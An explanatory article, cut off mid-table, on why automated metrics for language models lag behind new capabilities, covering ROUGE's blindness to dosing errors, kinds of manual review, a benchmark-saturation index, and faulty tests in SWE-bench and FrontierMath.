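# Why metrics for language models lag behind new capabilities, and how manual review can cover the gap

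## What metrics measure, why they arrive late, and what manual review is

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. One model can summarize a medical record, translate a contract and write working software, and its users keep finding new uses for it. A capability is an ability that holds across many tasks.

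People can judge a model's outputs by reading them, but this is slow. A metric is a faster alternative, a rule that turns outputs into a number without a person judging each one. Examples include the share of exam questions that a model answers correctly and the share of its programs that run without an error. A benchmark combines a fixed set of tasks with a metric for scoring them, which lets people compare models on equal terms. The definition in *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) also requires a community of researchers to adopt the combination as its shared framework. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and describes how new ones "get created and solved with clockwork regularity".

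Metrics tend to arrive after the abilities they measure. The period in between is early deployment, the first weeks or months in which real users rely on a new model, feature or use. The main check on quality during that time is manual review, in which people read and judge the outputs. Tests that exist before release only partly fill the gap. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

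### How a word-overlap score treats a wrong dose

Unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one right answer, a summary has many acceptable versions, so a program that scores summaries needs something to compare them with. Usually this is a reference set, which consists of inputs and answers that experts have agreed on. For summaries, the inputs are long documents and the answers are summaries that experts wrote. The best-known scores of this type are the ROUGE family (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation). One of them is still the standard automated score for summaries, according to *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods in medicine.

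The simplest member, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that the model's summary shares with the reference. Dividing that count by the length of the model's summary gives the precision P, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall R. The usual form of the score, which *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) sets out in full, combines the two:

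ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin each evening and returns to the clinic on Monday for a blood test." It has twenty words. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and ten times the intended dose can cause fatal bleeding.

| Model's summary | Shared words | P | R | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the reference | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same sentence with "50 mg" | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
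| "Warfarin 5 mg nightly; blood test at the clinic on Monday." | 9 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The summary with the wrong dose, which could kill the patient, scores 0.95, almost as high as the perfect copy, because the formula gives "5" the same weight as "the". In a 200-word summary, the same error would lower the score by only 0.005. The third summary is correct and arguably the most useful, but it scores 0.58.

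Real clinical notes show the same pattern. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (*Objectify, Don't Delete*, 2026) planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, into a public set of 40 reference notes from doctor-patient encounters. An unaltered note has a ROUGE-1 score of 1.0 against itself. Swapping the patient's sex lowered the score by 0.004, and inventing a normal examination finding lowered it by 0.016. Moving a sentence from the treatment plan into the patient's history did not change the score, because the words stayed the same. The largest drop, 0.030, came from a fault of style, rewriting the patient's main complaint as a wordy narrative.

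Newer scores compare meaning as well as spelling. BERTScore, for example, represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, then matches similar words. It did little better in this experiment, falling by 0.001 when the sex was swapped. On spine MRI reports, *Beyond Fluency* (2026) found that superficial structural changes lowered BERTScore by 11.5 percent and BLEU, another word-overlap score, by 12.6 percent, while reversing a negation ("no fracture" becoming "fracture") led to a drop of 6.6 percent. *ReEvalMed* (2025) similarly found that ROUGE-L, BLEU and METEOR often penalize harmless differences in style.

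Croxford and colleagues note that overlap scores can still do an adequate job when a summary consists of sentences copied from the source, which is how many older systems worked. The scores can also separate a very bad system from a good one. But in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of systems with the small score differences common in practice, and their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment for those pairs was near zero. For summaries of several medical studies at once, *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) found weak or no correlation between most automated scores and human ratings. Developers still report these scores, sometimes alongside a physician's review, as in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization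 in Cardiac Surgery*.

The reference set can itself be wrong. When clinicians checked the 40 notes that Gupta and colleagues used, they confirmed at least one unsupported sentence in 32 of them, and all 40 left out something the doctor and patient had discussed. One note records tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who came in with pain in the right arm.

### The steps of making a metric

Someone first has to notice that there is something to measure. In the case of the clinical notes, users noticed that some material was in the wrong section, a defect that ROUGE-1 can't detect. Over a year, clinicians rated 10,801 machine-written notes and left 3,496 comments, and a tenth of the users who left an unfavorable comment complained of this defect.

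The next step is to define success, which a complaint rarely does. "In the wrong section" covers several different faults, and some of these complaints reflect personal preference. Gupta and colleagues broke the complaint into narrow questions, such as whether a sentence in the history contains a plan or a definite diagnosis, and wrote down what may stay in the history, such as a patient's own words. *BetterBench* likewise begins its list of good practices with defining the capability and explaining how it translates into a task.

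The next step is to collect tasks. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that assist researchers, takes its tasks from logs of real working sessions. For one task, the builders restore the files to their state at the 31st request of a 42-turn session and let a new model carry on from there. Experts also have to supply the labels, meaning the right answers or the criteria for a good answer. For *CL-bench Life* (2026), which tests models on material from everyday life, this took about 13 hours of expert work for each context and its tasks. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, engaged 71 experts, whose records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 scoring criteria. The final benchmark kept 406 tasks.

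The builders must then check the score against human judgment, and a metric that looks finished can fail this check. Gupta and colleagues used judge models, which are language models that grade another model's outputs. These found 109 of 126 misplaced sentences that the researchers had planted, but only 13 percent of the misplacements that clinicians had marked in real use, because the planted errors were more clear-cut.

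Last, the metric has to enter routine use, with working code, documentation and somebody to maintain it. Publication adds further delay. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for papers that evaluate language models and found 18,574. On an index of general capability, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, and this gap grew by about four points a year. However, many of the testing dates are estimates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. In both cases, some of the gap comes from researchers choosing a cheaper model.

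Part of the delay is unavoidable, because several of these steps need outputs that exist only once the ability has appeared. People can complain about misplaced sentences in a machine's notes only after it has written some, and usage logs exist only after people have started using models for the task. Checking a metric against human judges requires outputs for both to grade, including the kinds of mistakes that real models make.

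However, people can and do write tests for abilities that no model has yet. The tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, come from practitioners' own workflows and pass through five gates, from the search for experts to final acceptance. Such a test can be ready early if someone foresaw the ability and how it would go wrong, but it helps less with uses that nobody planned.

Automation can shorten the work. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), on the foundations of early reading, uses software for extraction and question drafting, and experts for the final review. *EvalBuilder* (2026) gives a model sixteen hours to build a benchmark of about fifty tasks. But it also gives the model reference scores for existing models and instructs it to collect their responses, and the refinement stage in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) also uses a model's answers. Automation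 may therefore greatly reduce the hours experts spend, but building a benchmark still has to wait for model outputs.

### Saturation and the missing metric

Metrics lag in two ways, and each needs a different fix. One is saturation, which occurs when a benchmark's top scores are near its ceiling and too close together to tell the best models apart. Researchers have devised a formula for this condition. A saturated metric once worked, but its tasks are now too easy for the best models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts from a scenario in which capabilities improve faster than people can develop and validate new benchmarks, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats saturation as a structural problem for any fixed test. The fix is to create harder tasks or analyze the existing results in finer detail.

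The other form is the missing metric, where an ability, use or fault has appeared but no automated test for it exists yet. Harder tasks don't help because there is no test to make harder. Someone first has to notice what is new. This form is easy to overlook because an old metric will usually still produce scores for the new use. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* describes a case in which no ideal summaries of the patient records exist. The researchers could compute ROUGE only against the source record, and a good summary scores low on that comparison merely because it is short.

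New abilities and uses can also arrive without a new model. A vendor may add a feature to a product that a hospital or office already runs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops with officials and outside experts. Some participants named "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" as a difficulty. A model can also be given a better prompt or a tool, such as a search engine or access to patient records. The evaluation group METR found, in work cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, that on some tasks such changes matter more than the step from one model version to the next.

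Users also find new uses for the tools they have. An employee who has a tool for summarizing letters may try it on insurance appeals, and the employer may never hear of it. A participant in the NIST workshops complained of not knowing who uses which systems, including on personal devices. In medical research, *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models emerged between two updates of the review as a new tool for extracting facts from trial reports. Suitable metrics already existed for that job, but the reporting of measured results such as recall got worse.

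### Four kinds of manual review

Most commonly, the user checks each output. A doctor reads the draft note before signing it, or a lawyer reads the draft letter. This covers every output, requires no extra staff, and gives the review to someone who knows the case. However, habit and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) make users less attentive. User ratings are a poor substitute for a close reading. Even the notes that clinicians gave the top rating of five left out about 21 percent of the relevant facts, as measured by the judge models.

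Staff can instead audit a random sample of outputs, which gives a fair estimate of how often errors occur across all outputs, including errors that no user reported. But the sample can miss rare faults. If one output in 200 contains a certain fault, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 61 percent of the time. Staff would need to sample about 600 outputs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

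In a third method, staff review cases flagged by a complaint, a low rating or a warning from a judge model. This can find many errors per hour of work. In the 40 reference notes, clinicians working without flags marked 44 sentences as unsupported by the conversation. After a reviewer went through every disagreement between the clinicians and the judge model, the count rose to 102. That reviewer could see the judge model's verdicts and may have leaned towards them. The method misses errors that trigger no flag, so flagged cases alone cannot give an error rate.

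In the fourth kind, experts explore without a fixed list of faults to check. They try odd or difficult requests and follow up whatever looks wrong. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is one version. Free exploration doesn't produce an error rate either, but it works best when a metric is missing because it can find faults nobody has named yet. The wrong wrist was found this way, and a few such oddities prompted Gupta and colleagues to have the whole set checked.

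All four take staff time, often from people who are hard to replace. A judgment about a drug dose needs a clinician or pharmacist, and one reader may not be enough. When a second clinician reread ten of the 40 notes, agreement on which sentences were unsupported was only moderate (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Croxford and colleagues describe a paradox in which hospitals adopt these tools to relieve clinicians, then need the same clinicians to evaluate them. Producing the labels for a future metric also takes these clinicians' time.

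The volume of outputs grows with every new user, and participants in the NIST workshops named the difficulty of scaling human review during fast rollouts as one of the barriers to monitoring. If a hospital's model writes 2,000 summaries a day and each takes three minutes to check against the record, checking them all would take 100 hours, the full working day of twelve or thirteen people. Checking a random sample of 5 percent would take five hours and leave 1,900 summaries unread.

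## A study of sixty benchmarks and how they stop separating models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues proposed a formula for measuring saturation and applied it to 60 benchmarks. They rated 29 of them as highly saturated.

The researchers first collected 190 benchmarks from 61 technical documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept only those that appeared in at least five documents, were text-only, and had clear scoring rules and a fairly current leaderboard (a public table of models' scores). They found two more by searching highly cited papers, then added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests.

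The final 60 benchmarks are between one month and nine and a half years old and range in size from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, language and who wrote the questions, and a second person reviewed each record.

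### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically, but in stagnation they are well below the benchmark's ceiling. Stagnation can end when a new type of model appears. Akhtar and Reuel's 2026 slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example.

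The study's definition of saturation does not depend on human performance. If all the top models beat people on a test but still differ from one another, the test is useful for choosing between them.

### The saturation index, step by step

A model's score depends partly on luck, because a different set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different result. For a model that answers a fraction s of n questions correctly, the usual estimate of this noise is the standard error:

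SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller effective sample size, by default the square root of n, because a few benchmarks are enormous. With the full n, the noise on those benchmarks would be close to zero, and the index would count almost any gap between models as real.

The next step is to estimate the noise in the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's score, s₅:

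SE(gap) = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

Dividing the gap by its noise gives a ratio R, and the saturation index S follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

S = exp(−R²)

If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. The researchers call an index very low below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high from 0.9.

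Suppose the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best 90 percent on a benchmark of 2,500 questions. The square root of 2,500 is 50.

| Step | Effective size of 50 | All 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) | 0.0736 + 0.0900 = 0.1636 | 0.1636 |
| SE(gap) | 0.0572 | 0.0081 |
| R | 0.02 / 0.0572 = 0.35 | 0.02 / 0.0081 = 2.47 |
| S | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| Category | High | Very low |

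The same scores on the same test therefore count as highly saturated or hardly saturated, depending on a setting that the researchers chose. To check how much this matters, they recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks with the full number of questions. The original and recalculated rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order, but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category, and most of the others moved to a neighboring one. The index is thus fairly reliable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but the headline count of 29 could change a lot with a different setting.

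Neither setting suits every benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, and the index is 0.92. Using all 500 questions would lower the index to 0.14, in the low category, even though a standard significance test would still find no reliable difference between first and fifth place. Using the square root causes the opposite problem on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. The first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart, which is 1.23 standard errors with the effective size, less than the 1.96 the researchers require for a reliable difference. With all 2,500 questions, the gap would be 8.7 standard errors.

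The formula also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as having reached it. LiveBench, whose top models score around 79 percent, has an index of 0.99, which the paper describes as stagnation. On some of the 29 benchmarks, progress may therefore have stalled before models came close to the maximum score. A two-point gap even produces a higher index in the middle of the scale (0.96 for scores of 52 and 50 percent) than near the top (0.88 for 92 and 90), because scores in the middle are noisier.

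The formula also simplifies by treating the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. Models normally answer the same questions, so comparing their results question by question can usually detect smaller differences.

### Six explanations for why benchmarks saturate

Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9 percent were already in the high or very high category, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than 60 months old. The difference is not statistically significant. The figure for young benchmarks matters more for early deployment, since it suggests that buyers often can't use even a recent test to determine which leading model is best.

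Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about what speeds up saturation. The first was that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, whose builders keep the questions secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training text, a problem known as contamination, and the model may then recall an answer it couldn't work out. The paper cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude filled in missing parts of real test questions with suspicious accuracy.

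Even so, public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation. The paper rejects the hypothesis on this basis, which goes too far. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, allows a more direct comparison. OpenAI funded it and had access to some of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, held back the rest. If access had inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the problems the company could see. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of those held back. On the hardest set, Tier 4, it did better on the held-back problems, solving 55 percent of them and 25 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically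 significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems, five of which were held back, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Keeping questions private is still worthwhile because it makes a high score easier to believe. It can't keep scores low, since a model that really improves will do better on private questions too. Secrecy also makes testing harder. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation behind ARC-AGI declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the private questions.

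The other hypotheses fared little better:

- **Language.** English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. The researchers attribute most of the difference to age.
- **Authorship.** Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. This is the best-supported design choice in the study, although the groups differ so much in age that the researchers still call age a confounding factor. Fully synthetic benchmarks also had low saturation, but they are recent.
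- **Answer format.** Multiple-choice tests and tests with free-form answers did not differ meaningfully, even though multiple choice lets a model guess.
- **Age and popularity.** Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age.
- **Templates.** Tests that generate questions from a fixed pattern, such as "What is the capital of ...?", did not differ significantly from the rest.

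When the researchers put all these properties into one statistical model, age and the number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. They suggest that developers gradually optimize their models for a fixed target, but the data cannot establish this. Older tests may also have been easier from the start, and they have more known faults. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems averaged 51.5 months old, compared with 30.9 for the other 20. The selection rules could also have affected the age trend. Benchmarks needed a current leaderboard to qualify, which probably excluded some old tests that people had stopped running because they were saturated.

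Leaderboards also mix results from different test setups, and the setup can affect a score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the third version of ARC-AGI as saturated, with a score of 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score for a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. In the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, it scored 62.7 percent.

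Saturation can also be good news, since models that score near the ceiling of a valid benchmark may have mastered the task. It is a problem when noise or faulty questions hide differences that still matter, as with SWE-bench Verified, a software test that rejected some correct solutions. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a test with known faults the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that a question about the model's abilities has been settled.

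### How quickly two hard tests filled up

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. On 27 of them, a model from at least one of these companies had reached 80 percent. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and only two from before 2023. An 80 percent cutoff is cruder than the saturation index, since a test can still separate models that score above it, but it shows how few older tests remained difficult.

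Humanity's Last Exam was designed to last longer. The paper that introduced it (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from Anthropic, scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with tools such as web search, according to an online copy of the model card's section on the test. To keep the model from looking up the answers, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the test and marked any answer found to come from one as wrong.

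Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 even faster. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its problems, typically by spending weeks on a small research project and condensing the result into a question whose answer a program can check. Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The model also solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

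The two scores come from different versions of the test. While testing its models, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected. Epoch AI then had two language models look for suspicious problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians checked the problems by hand. The corrected version, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates to June 12, 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of the whole collection. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of these are public and don't count towards the usual score, so a score of 97.6 percent means the model solved 40 of 41 problems.

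There is some evidence of real mastery. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but this solution was close to Pantone's own.

Epoch AI's verdict uses a different definition of saturation from the index. Between them, models had solved every problem at least once over many attempts, but their individual scores were still well apart, with Claude Fable 5 at 90.2 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0. For these two and GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives only a moderate index of about 0.44. The test can still rank those three models, but it has almost no room left to measure a better one.

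### Larger, fresher and retired benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger test sets, and their data link size with lower saturation. But much of that link is built into the formula for the saturation index, which includes the number of questions. Scores of 92 and 90 percent give an index of 0.95 on 500 questions and 0.46 on 100,000. A larger test does detect smaller gaps between models, but the study provides little evidence of any other benefit. Adding questions of the same difficulty also won't help once the best model can answer nearly all of them.

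The researchers also suggest reporting results by subject or skill, which is an easier way to get more from an existing test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from Epoch AI's index of general capability. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone who used the overall score to choose a model for writing code would pick the wrong one. For small gaps like these, the researchers also want leaderboards to publish margins of error, so that readers don't mistake noise for progress.

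Another proposal is to keep replacing the questions. The paper cites Dynabench, a platform that continually collects new questions designed to make current models fail, but offers no measurements of how well this works. Its own case studies of two benchmarks with changing content are discouraging. LiveBench, which is updated regularly, has one of the highest indexes at 0.99, and LiveCodeBench is at 0.77. New questions help protect against contamination, since a model can't have memorized a question written after its training, but to prevent saturation they also have to get harder as models improve.

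The researchers also want the builders of a benchmark to decide in advance when they will revise or retire it. The study does not test whether such rules help, but one reason to want them is that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it, as Deveci and Ataman found. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Indian models show their strongest results on MMLU and MATH-500, but the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores on either, so nobody can compare the models directly on those tests. A missing score does not prove that a test is saturated, since a developer may also leave it out because of cost or because the result is unflattering.

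The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) could provide the measure needed to trigger a retirement rule. It combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room they have left to improve on it, and how influential it is. MMLU and GSM8K rate poorly despite still being influential, which suggests that saturation is the main cause. Retirement rules would be particularly useful in regulation because, as Akhtar and Reuel warn, governments often can't update an official list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

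Retiring a test helps only if there is something to replace it. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), Lambert observes that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old approach as using text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours. It declares this approach obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of these constraints, though doing so takes more time and money.

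Mathematics benchmarks have a convenient way to avoid saturation. They can use unsolved problems, because a computer can check a proof that no person has yet found. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a successor to Tier 4 made up of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. henry reports that GPT-6 Astra has solved two of them.

Most office and hospital work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Epoch AI suggests using existing human judging there, such as peer review or writing competitions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded the AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. This worked well, but such a test needs expert judges again for each new model.

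## Pass-or-fail tests for software and hacking agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Benchmarks for agents in software and computer security lag behind the models too, partly because they reduce a long piece of work to a single pass or fail. They lag even though these should be the easiest fields in which to score agents automatically, because a program can check whether another program works.

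### How an agent benchmark runs

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark for software agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the procedure. The agent receives a written report of the problem and a copy of the project's code from before anyone fixed it, then edits the files. A program applies these edits, known as a patch, and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The tests in the first set failed before the original human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Those in the second set passed before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent passes only if every test in both sets passes.

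Hacking benchmarks often use "capture the flag" challenges. In Cybench, which takes its tasks from four security competitions, the agent works on an isolated computer system and has to find a secret string of characters, the flag. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a program to compare the agent's answer with the correct flag, allows up to three attempts, and averages the results of three runs.

The checking program is often the part of a benchmark that takes the most work to build. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) notes that in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, each task's checker took twice as much effort as the task itself. The checker has to accept every correct solution, including those its author never thought of, and reject every wrong one.

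### Correct patches that fail

SWE-bench Verified is the product of a large manual review. In 2024, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and three of them labeled each task. They flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer saw a serious fault in it, which removed 68.3 percent. It chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10 percent of those 500 are flawed.

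That estimate was too low. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that a correct patch didn't need. One test looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a working patch that used another name would fail.
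- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the report never asked for. One human fix had dealt with three separate problems, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. A model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

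Some models passed faulty tasks, which was also a bad sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled in its written reasoning a setting from the software's release notes that was required by the tests but missing from the report. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

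On the replacement's 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. In the online discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a participant who had audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

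If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be incomplete patches, since the engineers also found tests that checked too little.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

The people who maintain a software project may reject a patch that passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided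 each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent.

Even after this adjustment, the approval rate was on average 24 points below the test score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

The gap probably overstates how far the agents were from useful work. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found weak signs that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that led the field when they were released.

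METR also asked the maintainers about 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. OpenAI's audit probably gave a different result because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

### Leaders too close to rank

Faulty tests matter most when the leading agents have similar scores. Dong and colleagues reanalyzed published results from eight agent benchmarks and grouped the agents into tiers whose members the data cannot reliably separate. In September 2024, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, they were within 3.6 points of one another and formed a single tier, with no significant difference within any of the 45 pairs. The top ten also formed one tier on Terminal-Bench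 2.0, which tests work at the command line, and two on OSWorld-Verified.

For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers could compare the gaps between neighboring agents on the leaderboard with the tests' errors, because another team had rechecked the top 30 agents' passing patches with stricter tests. These rejected 17.7 percent of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8 to 23.2 percent across agents. The gaps between neighbors are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

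Correcting the scores reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had not been exactly tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbors was already noise. The stricter tests did narrow the leading group from 23 agents to five.

Each of the top ten agents still solved only 76 to 80 percent of the tasks. Between them they solved 91 percent, so many of their failures were on tasks that another leading agent could do. A company choosing among these ten agents would probably learn more by trying two or three on its own code than by comparing their ranks.

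### Giving credit above the reference

Pass-or-fail scoring also ignores how good a passing solution is. ALE-Bench, for example, is a set of 40 programming contests in which solutions vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. Its official score, based on contest performance, separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs, counting each as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten fell into a single tier, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human.

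The obvious remedy is to make the tests harder to pass. The study evaluated this remedy by comparing 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers among the top ten later models | Earlier models that score zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at the level of the median human | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the level of the contest winner | 2 | 89% |
| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 1 | 0% |
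| Graded score with credit beyond the median human | 3 | 0% |

The higher passing threshold separates some of the newest models but makes nearly all the earlier ones look equally bad. A graded score separates models in both groups, although with only 40 problems the third tier is less certain than the first two.

The score that Dong and colleagues propose uses a measured quantity J, such as running time. It compares J with a baseline, J_base, and with a strong human or expert result, J_ref:

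s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the solution is valid and 0 otherwise, so a fast program with wrong results gets no credit. The baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1. Because the score is logarithmic, each doubling of speed adds the same amount.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a database query that takes 80 seconds. An expert has cut it to 20 seconds, and the pass-or-fail test uses that time as its threshold.

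| Agent's version | Speedup | Pass or fail | Graded score |
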